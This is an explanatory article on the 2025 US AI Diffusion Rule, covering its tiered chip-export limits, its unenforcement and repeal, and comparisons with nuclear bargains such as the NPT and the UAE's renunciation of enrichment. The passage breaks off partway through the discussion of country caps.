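# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: offering states AI chips in return for limits on AI development

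## What the AI Diffusion Rule was and what became of it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation on exports of advanced computer chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it in the government's official journal on 15 January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted the world's states into three groups and offered most of them computing power on conditions. One condition barred approved data centre operators from training the most advanced models outside a short list of allies. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

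### Chips, training and weights

A modern AI model is a program that runs a user's input through a long series of mathematical operations and returns text, an image or an analysis. Developers first design the operations and their arrangement, called the architecture. The model's output is close to meaningless until they train it. In training, they feed the model large quantities of data while an algorithm scores its output and repeatedly adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the weights as valuable property that needed guarding. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can reverse-engineer them, which may be much easier than training new weights. A thief who obtains the weights can copy them and send them anywhere in the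 world instantly.

Running a trained model, called inference, can use the same chips as training, but in very different amounts. Training a leading model uses a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Answering one user's question takes a few chips for a few seconds, though answering millions of users at once takes a large cluster again. A hospital in Nairobi can use a model that runs in Virginia without owning a chip or holding any weights, and BIS put no new restrictions on this kind of remote use.

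The case for controlling chips rested on the size of training clusters. Leading developers had increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and they planned clusters many times larger before 2030. BIS attributed AI progress only "partly" to this growth and to the growth in training data. But clusters are expensive, bulky and made of parts that must be shipped, so an exporting government can count those parts.

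BIS counts total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, the threshold for the strictest class of chip control. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into that class if its performance per unit area of silicon is high enough.

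### How an export licence works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the president controls exports of sensitive technology mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them to someone else within the same foreign country. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, opens with a short account of the law.

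A licence is permission that an exporter applies for, while a licence exception lets any exporter who meets its written conditions ship without applying. When an exporter has to apply, the outcome depends largely on the review policy that BIS has published for the item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse; under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why they should grant it; and under case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption.

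These review policies determine much of how strict export controls are in practice. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that a "prohibition" on selling certain memory chips to China was legally a licence requirement plus a presumption of denial. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control a great deal without changing the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

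Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips in question, so these chips never enter the United States. US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out in several versions for different goods. Under each version, a foreign-made item falls under US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The item must also meet a test based on where it is going or who will use it. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, are South Korean companies, but CSIS explains that Washington could restrict their memory chip sales to China because they make the chips with American machinery.

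Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Before January 2025, the licence requirement for advanced chips applied to a list of destinations, and to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed state wherever they were buying. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS replaced the list of destinations with the word "worldwide".

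### From China to the whole world

The controls began with China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced licence requirements for advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment used to make the chips, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Officials said China was using such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Applications to supply advanced chip factories in China faced a presumption of denial if a Chinese entity owned the factory, and case-by-case review if a multinational did.

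A year later, BIS tried to close gaps in the controls. The new rules adjusted the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They took effect on 17 November 2023, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Under a new headquarters test, a company needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a state under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer lawfully avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in an uncontrolled country. BIS was still citing press and other public reports of this practice when it argued for a worldwide licence requirement in January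 2025.

The wider controls covered many buyers whom Washington did not want to refuse. In October 2024 BIS offered them a faster route (Federal Register, 2024). A data centre operator could apply for approval as a "validated end user" and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to list current and potential customers, describe their physical and computer security, explain how much computing power each use required, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS could attach conditions, such as a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to countries of concern.

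US agencies judging an application would also consider whether the host government had given Washington assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An interested company's government would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments to give them. So three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, a private data centre's supply of chips already depended in part on assurances from the state where it stood.

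In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, and added 140 companies to its list of restricted foreign organisations. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* counts four far-reaching updates, including the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last months of the Biden administration. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) alerted clients in December 2024 to reports that further rules might arrive before the presidential transition on 20 January.

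BIS called the January rule a "logical extension" of the earlier controls. That fairly describes the legal machinery, but the aim had changed. The earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from particular destinations. The new rule addressed large numbers of chips going anywhere, because a large enough cluster can train a leading model wherever it is located. BIS therefore required a licence for every destination, then wrote exceptions for those it trusted. A data centre in Poland or Switzerland, which had needed no licence under the 2023 rules, now had to obtain one, qualify for an exception or win approval as a validated end user. BIS also put model weights under export control for the first time, but only those of the most advanced closed models. Models with openly published weights were exempt.

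### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the rule by citing US intelligence assessments that advanced AI models in the wrong hands could support military and intelligence work, make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It then gave three considerations for deciding how far to let the technology spread.

One concern was theft and diversion. Any export of advanced models, or the means to produce them, raises the chance that a hostile state will obtain them. BIS held that some risk remains even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. It thought the danger might be greatest for the largest and newest models.

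Another was the benefit of wider access. Organisations abroad might find uses for AI in medicine, education or climate research that American companies would miss, but to pursue them fully they would need large quantities of chips or the models themselves. The last was American leadership in the AI industry. BIS concluded that, to stay ahead, US developers might need to build large clusters abroad and store their models there, close to foreign customers.

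Two of the three considerations favor exporting chips, which largely explains why BIS set conditions and quantity limits on exports rather than banning them.

BIS also expected that what it called "staged" diffusion, in which the largest clusters and the most advanced weights spread slowly, would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before those models were widespread. This is the closest the rule comes to arguing for caution about AI itself. But as an export control, it did not slow down developers training models inside the United States.

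### Twenty-two months on the books

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes effect, one week before the change of president |
| 15 January 2025 | The text appears in the Federal Register |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| 15 May 2025 | Exporters' duty to comply begins on paper |
| 12 May 2026 | GAO finds that the rule is still legally in effect |
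| 19 November 2026 | The repeal of most of the rule takes effect |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed most of the rule's duties by 120 days, from January to May 2025, to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. This left the decision to enforce those duties to the next administration. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies could use the new licence exceptions and authorisations immediately. BIS also began counting exports against each country's allocation on 13 January and published the totals on a dashboard, which it last updated on 10 February.

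Two days before the duties were due to begin, the new administration called them off. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the under secretary in charge, Jeffery Kessler, instructed officials not to enforce the rule, which the department described as bad for innovation and diplomacy. The department would formally rescind and replace the rule later. There is therefore no record of how the conditions worked in practice, and the evidence consists of the rule's text, the reactions to it and what governments did afterwards.

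A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. It was also unclear from the press release whether Commerce had already rescinded the rule. GAO noticed that the web page used the word "announced" for the rescission, while the PDF version, dated one day earlier, used "initiated". Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the move fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force, and that the blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Agencies may set enforcement priorities, but Commerce had set aside licensing and reporting duties for everyone.

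By then BIS had already tried and failed to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule. It sent the repeal to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

This legal uncertainty left companies to make risk-based decisions about compliance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The greatest doubt was over whether the 2023 headquarters test still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that older requirement to a different section of the regulations, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain, and BIS was not enforcing the rule. BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied in guidance of 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement that had raised the question. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarises the guidance.

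The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips over a network. BIS stated there that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips, the control on model weights and a number of the licence exceptions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists two provisions that remained: a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Buyers in most countries no longer needed a licence simply because of where they were, but an advanced chip made in Taiwan with American tools remained under US jurisdiction wherever its buyer was.

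## What makes an exchange of access for restraint

In an exchange of access for restraint, a supplier gives a state a valued technology, and the state gives up a related activity in return. Sellers attach conditions to sales for many reasons, most of which do not create this kind of bargain. Governments have the longest experience of such bargains with nuclear technology, which can generate electricity or help build a bomb, and some AI proposals borrow directly from that experience.

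### Five conditions

Five conditions set such a bargain apart from other ways of controlling a technology:

1. The supplier offers something that the recipient values and would struggle to get elsewhere. If a rival sells the same thing without strings, the recipient has little reason to accept any.
2. The recipient gives up something it could otherwise do. A state with no nuclear engineers loses little today by promising never to enrich uranium, although the promise may bind a far more capable government in thirty years.
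3. Someone can check whether the recipient complies. Otherwise the supplier is paying for a statement of intent.
4. The recipient consents. It can turn the offer down and be no worse off than before the supplier made it.
5. Each side can rely on the other. A state that never builds its own industry cannot quickly replace a supplier that stops delivering, as India learned over fuel for its Tarapur reactors. The supplier, for its part, cannot take back knowledge once it has shared it.

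Real arrangements meet these conditions to different degrees. Consent is especially hard to judge because a powerful supplier can leave a recipient worse off for refusing without threatening it.

### Arrangements that resemble a bargain

In plain denial, the supplier refuses access and sets no conditions for getting it. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment in October 2022, for example, officials did not name any promise that Chinese-owned factories could make in return for the machines.

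Rationing limits how much each buyer gets, usually to spread a scarce good around or keep any one buyer from having too much. Wartime petrol coupons limited how far a household could drive each month, but the household had not promised the government anything in exchange for them.

A supplier may also give a state access because it is a friend, rather than in return for restraint. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann used data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements, signed by pairs of states between 1950 and 2000, to study why suppliers agreed to help. He found strong support for strategic motives, such as a democracy's wish to strengthen other democracies and its ties with them. He found very little support for the idea that suppliers were acting on norms against the spread of weapons.

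Security conditions on a sale are the easiest to confuse with an exchange of access for restraint, because the buyer makes promises. The promises BIS required of validated end users from October 2024 protect the chips those users buy, but do not require the host state to give up anything it might do with its own people, money and equipment.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers should share the peaceful uses of the atom. Under the plan in Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), states with nuclear programmes would give uranium and other materials to a new international agency. The agency would distribute them for uses such as farming and medicine, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). In this first version, the nuclear powers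 would have made much of the sacrifice by drawing down their own stocks.

The recipients' side of the exchange took its lasting form in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The treaty divides its members in two. A "nuclear-weapon state" is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other member is a "non-nuclear-weapon state". The main terms, in the text of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are these:

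| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | To accept safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | All members | To "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses |
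| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |

Article VI applies to all parties, but only states with nuclear weapons have any to give up. In practice, then, their side of the deal consists of Article VI and the help they owe under Article IV. In Article I, they also promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, though that suits their own interests.

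A state deciding whether to join the treaty in 1968 could tell much more exactly what it would give up than what it would get. A non-nuclear-weapon state had to begin negotiating its inspection agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the time it joined if that was later, and then had 18 months to bring the agreement into force. The nuclear-armed states promised to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date", with no deadline, no number of weapons to dismantle and no inspectors. Article IV also does not specify how much help any state must give.

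The treaty also allows members to build much of the industrial base for a weapon. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and nothing in the text bans enriching uranium or separating plutonium under inspection. A member can then leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. American officials later tried to close this gap state by state.

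### The United Arab Emirates gives up enrichment

Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the proportion to the few per cent that a typical power reactor needs, but the same machines, run for longer or in a different arrangement, can produce material for a bomb. Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, is the other route to bomb material. A state that buys its fuel abroad can run reactors for decades without enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel.

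The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in a March 2008 policy paper that it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing at home and rely on long-term foreign fuel contracts. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed a cooperation agreement with the UAE on 15 January 2009. The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to turn the UAE's policy into an explicit prohibition. They signed the new version on 21 May, and it entered into force on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. President Barack Obama told Congress that no American partner had accepted such an obligation before in an agreement of this type. His message accompanies the full text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009).

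Articles 6 and 7 show the difference between a condition on a sale and a restraint. Under Article 6, the UAE may not enrich or reprocess material that the United States supplies, or reprocess material that comes out of American equipment, unless both governments agree. Under Article 7, the UAE may not enrich or reprocess any material on its territory, or possess facilities for doing so. The UAE would break Article 7 by enriching Kazakh uranium in a centrifuge of its own design, even if no American product was involved.

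In return, the UAE gained thirty years of access to American reactors, components, fuel and know-how, but not to enrichment or reprocessing technology. The negotiators seem to have considered the UAE's dependence on foreign fuel. When deciding how much fuel the UAE could hold, the two sides had to account for the supply constraints that its renunciation created. The United States also promised not to withhold consent under the agreement for commercial advantage.

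The IAEA was mainly responsible for checking compliance. Before the United States would license any exports, the UAE had to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more tools for finding undeclared nuclear work. If the IAEA stopped applying safeguards for any reason, the United States could send its own inspectors, subject to the UAE's reasonable approval of the individuals. If the UAE materially breached Article 7, the United States could end cooperation and demand its equipment back, paying fair market value for it.

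The UAE has less assurance of fuel than the United States has of restraint, and could in principle lose its American fuel while still being barred from enrichment. The UAE "shall not" enrich, whereas the United States "shall endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable fuel supply. A failure to supply fuel is not among the breaches that let the other side withdraw. Even if the agreement lapses or cooperation ends, the ban on enrichment stays in force for as long as equipment or material covered by the agreement remains in the country and is still usable.

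It is harder to tell how much restraint the access produced. The UAE had announced its policy before it signed anything with Washington, and it had other potential suppliers. It built its Barakah power plant with South Korean assistance, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. The agreement probably did more to make the policy difficult to reverse than to change what the UAE intended to do in 2009. That still has some value to a supplier, since governments and their fears change over thirty years.

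### A neighbour gets easier terms

American policymakers hoped the UAE agreement would become a model, and people came to call its terms the "gold standard". Others saw a commercial cost. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020), a research centre at Columbia University, described the American requirements for nuclear cooperation as a difficult and controversial problem in US nuclear energy policy.

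In July 2026 President Donald Trump announced an agreement with Saudi Arabia on easier terms. The kingdom does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, and the deal includes a pathway to enriching uranium up to 20 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The administration says a separate inspection arrangement between the two countries is an adequate substitute for the protocol. The association, a Washington group that opposes the terms, replies that the arrangement appears to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. Enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of its commercial viability, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The institute expected the agreement to take effect in December 2026.

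Saudi Arabia's position was once closer to the UAE's. In a preliminary arrangement with Washington in 2008, it agreed not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies, the Arms Control Association reported in 2009. By holding out, it got a possible route to enrichment in 2026.

The UAE had tried to protect itself against this. In a minute attached to the 2009 agreement, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the United States must give the UAE the details on request and consult it about "the possibility of amending" the agreement, but it does not have to agree to an amendment. This is weaker than the right to renegotiate that Nour Eid, who wrote the AGSI analysis, described to the German broadcaster DW. A supplier can therefore keep to an agreement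 and still make the recipient regret it by asking less of a later customer.

### Did access buy restraint?

In the influential study *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used data on civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that states that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that suppliers had considered innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Civil projects leave behind skilled people and useful equipment, which make a weapons programme cheaper to start if the government later feels threatened. Fuhrmann concluded that the main suppliers should reconsider their willingness to help.

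Cause could run the other way. A government that is already interested in nuclear weapons has good reason to ask for reactors and training, and would appear in the data as a state that received help and then sought weapons. Fuhrmann's data also stop in 2000, nine years before any American partner renounced enrichment in an agreement like the UAE's. Many recipients had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build weapons, but the study mostly measures the effect of providing technology, and provides much less evidence about the effect of trading it for a demanding and well-policed restraint.

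Others doubt that nuclear help is so dangerous. Hymans (2011) studied Yugoslavia's part in international nuclear cooperation under Tito and argued that such programmes may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. One case cannot overturn a statistical pattern across many countries, but it shows that equipment and training do not always produce a working weapons effort.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a nuclear energy programme adds technical capacity but argues that its political effects work against proliferation. The programme attracts foreign attention, which makes secret weapons work easier to detect, and gives the state more to lose if suppliers impose sanctions. Miller attributes these effects largely to policies that governments adopted because they feared energy programmes would lead to bombs. If that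 is right, proliferation has been rare partly because of the conditions and monitoring attached to these programmes, and a supplier that dropped them could not count on the same result.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow came closer to testing the treaty's own exchange. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives member states nuclear assistance, which is part of what non-nuclear-weapon states get for giving up the bomb. Brown and Kaplow compared the agency's projects since 1972 with states' decisions to pursue nuclear weapons. States that received assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium ore to used fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The worry about cause applies here too, since states choose which projects to request. But the result also fits the design of the UAE agreement, in which the supplier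 shares reactors and withholds the steps closest to a weapon.

None of this shows what would have happened without the treaty. Nearly every state joined, which leaves few outsiders for comparison, and states that did not want weapons had the least reason to stay out. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) develop a formal theory of how the treaty could hold together. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union learned early that the spread of weapons disrupted their own alliances, and so colluded to force some states to comply. In their account, coercing every state would have been too burdensome, so the superpowers also needed a "grand bargain" attractive enough for most states to comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman support this theory with evidence from the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers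 reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the treaty and the institutions around it substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. This result is inferred from a model whose other predictions fit the data, so it deserves less weight than a direct measurement would. Fuhrmann's work suggests that suppliers mostly gave nuclear help for strategic reasons, not as a reward for restraint. That fits poorly with the bargain part of the theory but is less of a problem for the collusion part. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the nuclear precedent combined consent with pressure, and anyone who copies only the offer of help should expect less from it.

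### Carrying the idea to AI

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, made the comparison explicit six months before the AI Diffusion Rule appeared. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI as Eisenhower had hoped to use the American lead in nuclear technology. They would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting them. The suppliers would accept rules for themselves as well as set terms for others. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar commitment by the nuclear powers, but O'Keefe's plan begins with it.

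Proposals from 2025 emphasised American advantage more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the new administration keep some version of country tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Treating partners better is favouritism in the sense above. Deals with swing states could be genuine exchanges, depending on what Washington asked for.

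The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) suggested building secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that would keep both behind the United States in total computing power. It also proposed giving other countries access to useful AI applications so that they would feel less need for national computing clusters. This second idea is close to what the UAE did with nuclear fuel, since a state that can depend on buying the finished product has less reason to build the sensitive industry that makes it.

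Chips fit the nuclear pattern less well. A power reactor burns enriched uranium but cannot enrich any, so a supplier can provide fuel while withholding the dangerous ability to enrich it. A large cluster of AI chips can both answer hospital queries and train new models. Exporting one is more like exporting an enrichment plant on the understanding that the owner will make only reactor fuel, and the arrangement depends far more on inspection. Remote use of a model that runs in another country is closer to a fuel delivery, since the customer gets the service without the means to produce it. But the supplier can end that service overnight, while a reactor operator with fuel in storage has time to find another seller.

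The restraint is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear technology. Any uranium enrichment on UAE soil would break the country's promise, in 2039 as much as in 2009, because enrichment is a fixed physical process. A promise not to train the most advanced AI models is harder to pin down because what counts as most advanced changes every few months. The two sides would have to keep renegotiating the limit or let one of them set it.

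## Which states were offered how much computing power

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German company could buy as many advanced chips as it wanted once it had signed a certificate about their use. A Polish company could buy about 1,700 a year without a licence. To get more, it had to compete with other buyers in Poland for an allowance of about 50,000 over three years, or pass a security review that could entitle it to about 320,000. A Chinese company could expect to be refused chips wherever in the world it wanted to install them. These numbers are in Nvidia H100 equivalents, the usual unit for comparing AI chips in early 2025.

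### Three groups of states

Analysts called the groups Tiers 1, 2 and 3, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not use the word "tier" in its explanation of the rule or in the operative provisions. BIS drew up one new list of states, used an existing list of arms-embargoed states for another group, and put all other states in the remaining group.

Tier 1 is the new list of 19 entries. It names the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European states: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland.

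Tier 3 consists of the states under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts 23 embargoed states, including China, Russia and Syria. BIS left its strict controls on this group unchanged, with a presumption of denial for every licence application.

Tier 2 covered every other state, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen. BIS gave all of these states the same starting terms, whatever their size or relations with Washington.

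### The headquarters test

BIS carried its 2023 headquarters test over to the Tier 1 exception, which applied only if the data centre and the headquarters of both the chips' owner and the owner's ultimate parent were in Tier 1. Because India was not in Tier 1, the exception covered neither an Indian company's data centre in Frankfurt nor an American company's data centre in Mumbai.

The rule kept the worldwide bar from 2023 on chips for companies with a parent in Tier 3. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely. On their reading, BIS would treat Volvo as Chinese and restrict its access to chips, even though Sweden is in Tier 1.

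The rule is less clear about a Tier 2 company that wants to build in a Tier 1 state. BIS promised a presumption of approval for licences to Tier 1 destinations, but it also wrote that companies headquartered in Tier 2 would get that presumption only up to a country's cap. The Frankfurt data centre falls under both statements. Patel and colleagues concluded that its owner would need approval as a validated end user to install many chips there.

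### How BIS chose the Tier 1 states

BIS gave two criteria for the Tier 1 list. The government must have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the place must have an "ecosystem" that encourages firms to put advanced AI to good use. In explaining the chip controls, BIS described good use as advancing the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. In explaining the control on model weights, it described good use as activities with significant economic benefits. Switzerland and Singapore would presumably do better on the economic description than on the strategic one. BIS did not apply either description to any named state in the rule, so outsiders had to infer its reasoning from the list.

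*The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), in The Diplomat, interprets Tier 1 as made up of allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for CSIS, Harithas (2025) sorts the members into partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, close Western allies, and places that matter to the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Harithas infers that Washington also wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own, so even a dependable ally could be excluded if its institutions lacked the capacity.

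This filter is the most plausible explanation for the split within the European Union. Ten of its 27 members were on the list. Those left off included Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. Alliance cannot explain the difference, since Poland and the Baltic states belong to NATO and had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. EU members share a common law on exporting sensitive goods, but each enforces it separately, so BIS may have trusted some national authorities more than others. If it did, it published no evidence for the ranking. The rule also divided a single market in which goods normally move freely, since a German company would need American permission to send its chips on to a Polish buyer. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes this as fracturing the EU's internal market.

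Some of the other cases are easier to explain than others:

- **Singapore.** Patel and colleagues take its placement as a sign that US officials believed smugglers were moving many chips through Singapore to China. This fits the diversion criterion well.
- **The United Arab Emirates (UAE).** Harithas points out that it was a major investor in AI but remained outside Western intelligence-sharing.
- **India.** Its ties with Washington were growing closer, but it has a long tradition of non-alignment, which Harithas offers as the likely reason.
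- **Switzerland.** Harithas suggests neutrality. But Ireland is also militarily neutral and was in Tier 1, so neutrality cannot be the whole reason. Ireland ranked fourth among the Tier 1 states outside the US for planned AI data centre capacity, which may have helped it.
- **Israel.** It is a close security partner of the United States with a large technology industry, and none of these explanations fits it well. Harithas places it in Tier 2 without giving a reason.

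The diversion criterion probably decided most cases and political judgement the rest, so governments such as Poland's and Israel's had little idea what they would have to change.

BIS published no procedure, timetable or standard for moving a state from Tier 2 to Tier 1. It could have amended the Tier 1 list at any time, but the annual review it promised covered only the size of the allowances. The only list a Tier 2 government could join was a separate one for states that had given the US security assurances. Joining it raised a state's cap, but no state was on it when the rule came out.

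The United States did not offer any Tier 2 state unlimited access to AI chips in return for any promise, however strict. Tier 1 membership therefore looks more like a favour to friendly states than part of a deal that exchanged chips for limits on AI development.

### Five routes to chips

BIS set every limit in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has an advertised speed of 1,978.9 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. Patel and colleagues say that real programs fall short of the advertised speed by more than a quarter. The conversions below are for comparing allowances and overstate what the chips would do in practice.

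| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 exception | Companies located and headquartered in Tier 1 | None | None |
| Small-order exception | Buyers with no base or parent in Tier 3 | 26.9 million a year per buyer | About 1,700 |
| Licence under the country cap | Buyers in a Tier 2 state without validated status | 790 million per state for 2025 to 2027 | About 49,900 |
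| National validated end user | An approved company, in one named country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company headquartered in Tier 1 | 7% of its own total in any one Tier 2 state | Depends on the company |

Under the **Tier 1 exception**, a buyer could receive any number of shipments after signing one certificate. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

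Under the small-order exception, any one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. Exporters had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s).

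These orders did not count against the country cap, which covered only chips BIS had licensed, and BIS set no limit on the number of small buyers. Ten unrelated organisations in one state, each buying its full allowance for three years, would together have bought about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the cap. But those chips would have been spread among ten owners, and BIS was mainly worried about large clusters. BIS described the annual allowance as well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

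Rhodium Group notes that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count towards the cap. Powerful gaming graphics cards did not count either and could go to Tier 2 states without a licence, as long as the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centres.

**Licences under the country cap.** A buyer that wanted more than the small-order allowance and had no validated status needed a licence. Officials would presume approval until the licences for a given state reached 790 million TPP, a figure given in both the regulation and BIS's explanation of it, and would refuse applications after that. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a state that used it all in the first year would get nothing more under this route until 2028. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap, and BIS would subtract from the state's total any chips that buyers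 lost, broke or resold.

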